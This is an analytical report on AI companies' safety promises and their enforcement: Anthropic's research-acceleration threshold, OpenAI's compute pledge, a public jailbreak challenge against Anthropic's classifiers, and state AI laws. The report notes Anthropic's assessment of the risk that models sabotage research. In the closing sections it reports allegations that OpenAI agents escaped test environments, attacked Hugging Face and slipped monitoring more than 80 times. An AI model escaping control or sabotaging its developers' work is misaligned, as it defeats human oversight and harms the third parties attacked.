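Anthropic's threshold concerns a less visible danger than hacking. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous new abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

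In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its RSP and required an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from every threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work.

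Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old thresholds. Anthropic has since changed the definition twice.

| Version | When the threshold counts as met |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
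| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the doubled rate must also be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) called its wording a "working operationalization". Anthropic revised it five weeks later, after readers noticed that it could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is much more demanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled only if a single year now brings about that much.

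Besides the required pace, it must be plausible that AI's contribution to research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Version 3.1 required that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely".

An example with invented numbers shows how much the July change could matter. Suppose Anthropic's models once improved by 10 points a year on some scale without help from AI. Further gains have since become harder, so without AI's help the models would now improve by only 6 points a year. With it, they improve by 13. Under version 3.1 that pace is high enough, because 13 is more than twice 6. Under version 3.4 it would also have to reach 20, which is twice the original 10.

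In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at its current pace. This distinction is sensible, but other dangers depend on how much of the research AI is doing, even when overall progress is steady. For example, an AI system that does most of a company's research has more opportunities to tamper with it.

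The July change also came a week before 15 July, the date to which the August Risk Report's assessment applies. It may not have affected the result, since Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was below two. But the estimate was so close to the threshold that small changes to the definition could easily have determined the result.

Anthropic published that report on 14 August. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main systems.

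METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its faster progress in 2025. Under the July wording, a period of fast progress without much help from AI can become part of the baseline, so the 2025 pace may have made the threshold harder to reach.

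### A threshold met by future models

Anthropic changed its assessment in documents for prospective investors. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a version filed on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another version, filed on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

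It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

The two statements are compatible. The system card assesses one model, while the test of pace covers a series of models and lets Anthropic count progress it expects. Counting expected progress is reasonable because test scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores to show a doubling may act months late.

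Expectations are harder for outsiders to check, though. METR could calculate a factor of 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private report, but the public can't check a forecast it hasn't seen. According to METR, Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. The prospectus also doesn't identify those models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration.

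Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement of Anthropic's determination that it had reached the threshold, either in the company's newsroom or on the page for its safety policy, the RSP.

### What Anthropic then has to do

Version 3.4 of the RSP lists the measures Anthropic plans to have in place at this threshold. The table compares them with Anthropic's progress by 10 November.

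| Planned measure | Progress when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold |
|---|---|
| Complete major "moonshot" security projects | Two begun, with early stages "broadly achieved" |
| Record all critical AI development and have AI analyse the records | Open, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 |
| Assess its models' alignment systematically | Partly achieved, with the public goal retired in October |
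| Find more ways past its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do | Achieved in October |
| Report on all of this, with outside review | Next full risk report due by the end of February 2027 |

Only the red-teaming measure was clearly complete. The policy sets no deadline counted from the day Anthropic reaches the threshold, and it doesn't require the company to stop if the other measures aren't ready. So Anthropic could reach the threshold with most of the work unfinished and still comply with its policy.

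It is also unclear whether the determination triggers the compulsory outside review. The review is required only for reports on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic now defines as those it concludes have crossed the AI research threshold. As of November, Anthropic had decided that the company had met the threshold but had not named a model that had crossed it. Until it names one, it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review, under a power the Trust gained in April.

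The promises to delay use the same definition but extend further into the future. One applies when Anthropic is in the lead and covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so the November forecast could be relevant. But a clear lead would be hard to establish while OpenAI is reporting rapid progress towards an automated researcher. The other promise applies only if all of Anthropic's close competitors have strong protections. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if the company has good evidence of one of these situations.

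The burden of proof is an important difference from the Astra case. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If it acts when it "cannot rule out" the danger, as OpenAI did in August, it would impose restrictions. Under Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, it could wait until it concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 2024 policy, which required an affirmative case, was closer to OpenAI's approach.

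Anthropic made its November determination before any released model had clearly crossed the threshold. This is some evidence for its argument that the old promise to pause discouraged it from admitting that it had reached a threshold, since the admission was easier with so little at stake. But Anthropic was also describing its risks to investors, which gave it a separate reason to be candid, so the episode doesn't show that weaker consequences produce more honest assessments.

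### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment work. The RSP did not clearly require the delay, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had clarified in April that the RSP allows it to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using each new frontier model to help develop others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a release delay, but Amodei's essay treats the training delay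 and the pause in releases as separate measures.

Training could start even later "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This gives Anthropic a date for reviewing its progress, but outsiders have no way to judge that progress because Amodei did not set a test score that would satisfy the company or name an outside judge. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart its largest training run, but it first described many of the new controls.

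Outsiders may not know when the delay ends, because companies can begin training without announcing it. The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic might know when training starts, but they would need permission to say so publicly.

The delay will probably slow dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a model, so it is much less certain than OpenAI's record of where its computing power went, but the Astra figures make a small effect easier to believe. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, and its researchers can use the time and computing power to prepare a better training run.

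If the estimate is roughly right, most of the benefit must come from the safety work Anthropic completes during those weeks, or from its influence on others. Amodei hopes for both. He described Anthropic's approach as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and he favours laws that could stop companies from training or releasing models until they have adequate safeguards.

Other companies could follow Anthropic's example more easily if they knew what it was waiting for. Anthropic could publish a list of the security and alignment work it wants to finish before training begins, leaving out details that would help attackers. If it then started in January with some of that work incomplete, it would have to explain why it was satisfied.

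## What a missed target costs

If Anthropic starts training in January with some of its security work unfinished, the harm to the company will depend on who notices and how much they mind. A company has a financial reason to keep a promise only if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds what the company would gain by breaking it. AI companies have missed too few public targets for anyone to measure that penalty well, but companies in other fields have missed hundreds.

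### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble Anthropic's Roadmap goals in that companies set them voluntarily, attach a date and report on their own progress. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The companies had reported their targets to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

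| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the result was known | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair's target was one of those that vanished. The airline's financial statements didn't mention it when 2020 arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

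Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one, so an unreported result isn't always a failure. But among the companies that had promised an absolute cut and then gone quiet, 63.2% would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that went quiet, about 202 would have failed without reporting it, more than twice as many as reported a failure. The true failure rate would be about 28%. This is a rough estimate, since the other companies may have done better or worse.

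The press reported missed targets at only three of the 88 companies that had them (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) and reported none of the disappearances. The researchers also compared how outsiders reacted when companies announced targets and when they missed them.

| | After the announcement | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | No significant change | No significant change |
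| Tone of environmental news coverage | Improved | No significant change |
| Environmental ratings | Improved | No significant change |
| Companies the press covered | 89 | 3 |

Companies gained a little goodwill by setting targets, and Jiang and colleagues detected no loss of goodwill when companies missed them. With only 88 missed targets to study, the researchers could have overlooked a small penalty. They also checked whether outsiders had been forgiving because of the pandemic, because the targets were ambitious or because they already knew the company was behind, but none of these explained the result. The one exception was that the ratings agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

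Only 26 companies admitted their failure in their own sustainability reports, and all three that got press coverage were among them. After the articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell by about 5.8% and 4.2% relative to what the researchers would have expected over roughly two weeks. Both companies also received shareholder proposals on the environment the following year. Two share prices prove very little, because many things can move a share by 5%. But if the falls were a reaction to the news, investors punished only companies that had admitted their failure.

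By contrast, earlier research has linked missed earnings targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives and bad press. Companies report earnings on known dates, under common accounting rules, and auditors check the annual figures. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving emissions results their own announcement dates so that journalists and investors know when to look.

AI companies get far more attention than most of the 1,041 companies in the climate study did. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the news reached a general audience within a day or so. Journalists are much less likely to write about Anthropic moving a single Roadmap goal by four months, so the study's low detection rate may be a fair guide for minor goals but not for famous promises.

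### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power (mostly specialised chips) it had "secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

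The promise gave a number and a time period, but people could read it in very different ways. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports three readings described by a member of the team's circle. The table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing power a year. The numbers for the last reading are illustrative.

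| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Very little until the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it got a much smaller amount from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. On the first reading of the promise, OpenAI was clearly failing to keep it, but on the third, it could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still been on schedule.

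Other teams' work could also count under the announcement, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many of them to contribute. Still, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet", so applicants would reasonably have expected the team to get a large share of the chips.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time (Fortune, 2024). Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. OpenAI explained the team's closure by saying it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

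Two months later, five US senators questioned OpenAI about its safety practices. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, they asked what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it wasn't, what the real percentage was. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) described as covering "safety-related research over multiple years". The next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

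Altman's version leaves out the words "secured to date", so it could commit OpenAI to much more computing power than the original did. It could also be much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count all its "safety efforts" towards the 20%, including its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to that existing work.

The original four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that it has time. The promise has probably also become easier to keep. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the 20 units in the example would have been 20% of its total in July 2023 but only 2.5% three years later. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much computing power it has devoted to the problem since 2023 and what it counted.

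The visible consequences were lost staff, bad press and awkward questions from senators. Investors don't seem to have minded much. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026. It might have been worth more if it had kept its safety researchers happy, but nobody can measure that. Resignation is also an odd way to punish a company for neglecting safety, because the people most likely to resign are those who would have pushed hardest from inside for the company to keep its promise.

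### The governor's letter

The Bank of England has less freedom to quietly abandon a target. The British government sets the Bank's 2% inflation target and reconfirmed it in October 2026, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must exchange open letters with the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister.

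HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what the governor has to explain:

- why inflation has moved away from the target, and the outlook for it
- what the Bank is doing in response
- how long it thinks inflation should take to return to the target
- what trade-off it has made between stable inflation and stable output
- how its approach meets the government's objectives

The governor must write again after three months if inflation is still outside the range.

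Governor Andrew Bailey's letter of 30 April 2026 is a typical example (Bailey, 2026). Inflation had reached 3.3% in March, and he attributed the overshoot to persistent services inflation and to energy prices, which the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up. He expected inflation to be higher later in the year and explained that the Bank had kept its interest rate at 3.75%. The Chancellor replied the same day, acknowledging his forecast, in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026). Nobody fined the Bank or made it change its decision. The governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters again in September, and the Bank raised its rate to 4% in November, according to the Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026).

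These letters were once very rare. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from the target to require one perhaps 40% to 60% of the time, but the first letter took ten years to arrive, according to the Bank's evidence to MPs, reported in Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Inflation has been well above target for much of the past five years, and the governor wrote at least five letters between June 2025 and September 2026. Frequent letters are probably less embarrassing than rare ones, but each still gives critics a dated forecast to check.

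Economists disagree about how much inflation targets achieve. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2005), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that didn't. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there, so it had more room to fall. After adjusting for this, Ball and Sheridan found no evidence that targets had helped.

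Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson found more encouraging evidence in 2010, when they used bond prices to estimate the inflation investors expected many years ahead. In Britain, those expectations stopped responding to economic news after the government made the Bank independent in 1997, apparently because investors had become more confident that the Bank would bring inflation back under control. Britain had adopted a target in 1992, so the target alone can't explain the change. The duty to write letters began in 1997, along with independence and several other reforms, and the study can't show whether it contributed.

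The research therefore gives some support to a package that includes an independent central bank and a public target. It offers little evidence of what a duty to explain achieves alone, and even less of what one would achieve at a company. The Office for National Statistics, not the Bank, calculates inflation, and the Bank can't drop the target after a bad month. The Bank also has no competitor that gains customers when it raises interest rates. An AI company usually chooses its own goal and measures the result itself. It can also drop the goal, and it can make money by breaking its promise.

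An AI company could still copy the fixed trigger and the list of questions. Under Anthropic's current rules, readers may have to wait until the end of February 2027 for a full account of the alignment goal the company retired in October. A better rule would give the company 30 days to write a letter explaining why it missed a goal, what it is doing instead and when it expects to finish. It would then write another letter every three months until it finished. The company could address these letters to someone with the power to respond, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.

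### Bonds that charge for failure

A company can also agree to pay if it misses a target. For example, the interest rate on a sustainability-linked bond rises if the company that issued it fails to meet an environmental or social goal. This increase, called a step-up, is usually 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points).

The Italian energy company Enel issued the first of these bonds in 2019 and became the largest issuer. For 2023, it promised to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generated. It emitted 160 grams, about 8% over its target.

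The miss raised the interest on ten bonds, which made up about a third of the €29.5 billion of such bonds that Enel had issued, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* gives the amounts in each currency, which can be used to calculate the yearly cost, assuming one euro was worth $1.07.

| Bonds | Principal | Extra interest each year at 0.25% |
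|---|---|---|
| In euros | €5.75 billion | €14.4 million |
| In dollars | $4.75 billion | $11.9 million, or about €11.1 million |
| Total | About €10.2 billion | About €25.5 million |

This agrees with the €25 million a year given in GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB*, which puts the total cost at up to about €96 million if all the bonds remain outstanding until maturity. The yearly penalty was roughly 0.4% of Enel's 2023 ordinary net income of about €6.5 billion. Before the result was known, IEEFA, an energy research institute, had called the possible cost "insignificant" to Enel's finances.

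Enel had also tied loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit facility. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the facility's interest rate would rise by only five basis points. If Enel borrowed the full amount, it would pay an extra €6.75 million a year, though companies rarely use all of such a facility.

Enel had to pay a small penalty even though it had a good excuse. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies run coal plants longer than planned. GlobalCapital thought this explanation had saved Enel from losing face, which would probably have hurt more than the money. An excuse can remove most of the embarrassment from a missed Roadmap goal or an inflation letter, but a bond contract can require payment whatever the reason for the miss.

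GlobalCapital reported earlier that other companies have also paid for missing targets, including the Greek utility Public Power Corporation and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen. These cases show that companies sometimes set targets they can miss. But investors still question how ambitious the targets are, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*.

*Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), by Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon, compares sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary ones. Investors accepted lower interest on the sustainability-linked bonds, and in most cases the issuer saved more than the largest penalty it could face. Those issuers would therefore pay less than on an ordinary bond even if they missed their targets.

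Imtiaz Ul Haq and Djeneba Doumbia identified other weaknesses in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022), a World Bank working paper. Some companies set the test date close to the bond's repayment date, leaving little time for the higher rate to apply. Others keep the right to repay early, which can let them avoid some or all of the penalty.

The cost of missing a target depends heavily on the test date. Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for ten years with a 0.25-point step-up, and investors accept 0.1 points less interest because of the target. The company saves €1 million a year, or €10 million in total. If the test comes after five years, failure costs €2.5 million a year for the remaining five, or €12.5 million. If it comes after nine years, failure costs €2.5 million, and the company ends up €7.5 million better off despite missing its target.

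Bondholders also have mixed motives, because they receive more interest if the company misses its target. On the day Enel told investors about the higher payments, one of the affected bonds did better than a comparable Enel bond without the target. Bondholders might therefore be poor judges of whether a company has met its target. A safety bond for an AI company would work better if an independent auditor made that judgment, or if the penalty went to a recipient other than investors, such as a fund for safety research.

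### Paying people to show that a safeguard failed

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude protected by its new Constitutional Classifiers online for a week and invited the public to get past its safeguards. Participants had to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another. Anthropic soon added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on every question.

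The 339 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, more than it had first advertised. Leike, who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, announced that the system "got broken".

In Anthropic's earlier private test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The version in the public challenge was much easier to use, and outsiders broke it in about a week. If Anthropic hadn't run the public challenge, it could have kept citing the earlier result.

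The $55,000 in prizes was a trivial penalty for Anthropic. The prizes mattered because they made people more likely to expose a failure. They came to about $15 for each hour participants spent, far less than Anthropic would have had to pay professional testers. Participants also stood to gain from finding a failure and had no reason to hide one, whereas an auditor may hope that the company will hire it again.

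An unclaimed prize is reassuring only if it is large enough to attract skilled people. Suppose an expert expects to work 100 hours for a 5% chance of winning $20,000. The expected pay is $10 an hour, and most experts would do something else unless they enjoyed the challenge. Criminals or governments might also pay more for a working jailbreak than the company does.

The challenge also wasn't a full success criterion, because Anthropic set no bar for the classifiers and didn't promise to do anything if they failed. It could have promised, for example, to delay the release of its next model until the classifiers had survived 5,000 hours of paid attacks without a universal jailbreak. If they had then failed, the delay would have hurt Anthropic far more than paying the prize.

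### What a month's delay is worth

A promise like that would test whether these penalties can offset the gain from releasing a model on time. No company publishes that gain, but Anthropic's growth in 2025 allows a rough estimate. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion in August, an increase of around $500 million a month.

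If releasing a model a month late moved all this growth back by a month, Anthropic would lose about $500 million of revenue over the following year. This is a high estimate, because new customers and products would have brought some growth without a new model. If only a fifth of the growth depended on the release, the loss would be about $100 million. The lost profit would be smaller, because running models is expensive. But a company that permanently lost its lead could lose much more than a month's growth.

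The table compares the penalties with these two estimates. The last row is hypothetical and uses the $183 billion valuation that Anthropic announced at the same time.

| Penalty | Size | Compared with a gain of $100 million | Compared with a gain of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak prizes | $55,000 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Enel's extra interest for one year | About $27 million | 27% | 5% |
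| Enel's extra interest over the life of the bonds, at most | About $103 million | 103% | 21% |
| A 1% fall in Anthropic's value | $1.83 billion | 18 times as large | 4 times as large |

A step-up on Enel's scale would do little to stop an AI company from releasing a model early. For the penalty to reach $500 million a year on $10 billion of debt, the interest rate would have to rise by five percentage points, twenty times Enel's increase. Investors would probably welcome such a bond, but few finance directors would agree to it. Tying executives' bonuses to the target might have more effect for less money, because the people deciding on the release would lose some of their own pay. That would depend on their not having chosen an easy target as well.

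Damage to reputation is potentially the largest penalty in the table, but also the least certain. If everyone notices a broken promise and the company loses 1% of its value, the loss easily exceeds both estimates of the gain. If the chance of press coverage is only 3 in 88, as it was for the missed emissions targets, the expected loss falls to about $62 million, which is below both estimates. The climate study found no significant fall in share prices on average, so even 1% may be too high for most missed targets.

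Companies can make a broken promise much harder to overlook, though they can't do much to make investors care about it. A fixed date for announcing results, an outside judge and a duty to explain every miss would all cost far less than a five-point step-up. If these measures raised the chance of detecting a miss from 3 in 88 to 9 in 10, the expected loss in the example would rise from $62 million to about $1.65 billion.

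## When a public promise can be enforced by law

A law can raise the penalty for breaking a promise and the chance that somebody finds out. Unlike a journalist, a state attorney general can demand a company's internal records, and a court can order the company to pay or to change what it does. But no general law requires a company to do whatever it has announced. Someone who wants to enforce a safety promise usually has to show that the company broke a law about safety frameworks or misled the public or investors.

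| Law | Who can act | What they must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company broke its own framework, or made a materially false or misleading statement about it or about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
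| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company broke the Act's rules, intentionally or through negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, or anyone who lost money or property | A practice was unlawful or unfair, or likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation, in prosecutors' cases only, plus repayments and court orders |
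| Securities Act of 1933, section 11 | Buyers of newly issued shares | The company's registration document was materially false or misleading | The buyers' losses, up to the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5, on securities fraud | Investors or the federal securities regulator | The company misled investors knowingly or recklessly | Investors' losses, plus fines in the regulator's cases |

### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

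The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself.

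SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model for 30 days before release. Testing one for only 20 days would break the law, unless the company had first changed the framework to require only 20.

The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to follow the framework. It covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models or about how it manages that risk. Anthropic can miss a Roadmap goal without breaking SB 53, but it could violate the ban by falsely announcing that it had met a goal on preventing catastrophes. The ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances.

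SB 53 also makes broken promises easier to discover. A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

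The fines are small compared with what a company might gain by releasing a model a month earlier. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 1% of the lower estimate above and 0.2% of the higher one. Lawmakers originally proposed $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the lower cap among the late amendments, along with the good-faith exception and narrower definitions of the incidents that companies must report.

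New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, went through a similar process. The version legislators passed that June would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Legislators then agreed with Hochul to remove the ban, cut the fines and bring the law much closer to California's.

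The European Union's AI Act is stronger in two ways. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", whatever they have promised. The largest possible fine also rises with turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but the Commission can consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine. If a developer in talks with the Commission offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding. But the Act exempts research and testing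 before a model goes on the market, so promises about internal experiments may be harder to enforce.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

One public accusation shows how a case under SB 53 might work. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed in it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk:

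- hacking
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

For each, it would assign the model a tier from one to three, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety documents for these models contained no tiers. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of companies under the law, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." They then have to follow those rules.

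OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. It had assessed all these models under the Preparedness Framework, which is how Astra was designated Critical for hacking. But the Midas Project objected that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that had just become widely known because OpenAI's agents had escaped.

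OpenAI's reply doesn't explain what happened to the tiers. A company can't normally replace an assessment it has promised with a different one, even a better one. But the public record shows only that OpenAI didn't publish any tiers, and it may have assigned them internally. If it did, it may still have broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework, with the results, when it releases a new model. A tier would seem to be one of those results, though OpenAI could argue that its existing summaries were enough. If OpenAI assigned no tiers at all, the simpler charge is that it didn't follow its framework.

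The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each model's four missing tiers separately. Neither sum would matter much to OpenAI, but a court's finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might.

The Midas Project had made a similar claim in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had treated that model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI had released it without the special safeguards its policy required. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if a model combined hacking ability with the ability to act independently for long periods. Vague wording can therefore help a company defend itself against legal claims as well as public criticism.

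The Midas Project can't bring either case, because only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and wider monitoring of whether AI companies are obeying state law. There is no public sign that the state has acted on the missing tiers. It did sue OpenAI in November, but under older laws.

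### California's case against OpenAI

California's Unfair Competition Law long predates modern AI and covers almost any business. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under it on 16 November 2026, and also accused the company of being a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI repeatedly reassured the public about its safeguards while knowing they were inadequate. The table lists the main reassurances, as California describes them, beside the state's allegations. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

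| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to stop them breaking out | Hundreds of agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
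| It monitored its models robustly | Its monitoring had alarming gaps |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training models and experimenting with them |

None of these reassurances sets a date or a numerical bar. That could make the case harder, because people can disagree about whether monitoring was "robust". "Constant oversight" is easier to test, because it depends on whether someone was watching. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Outsiders usually can't check a claim like that, but California can use subpoenas. It complains that OpenAI answered them with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

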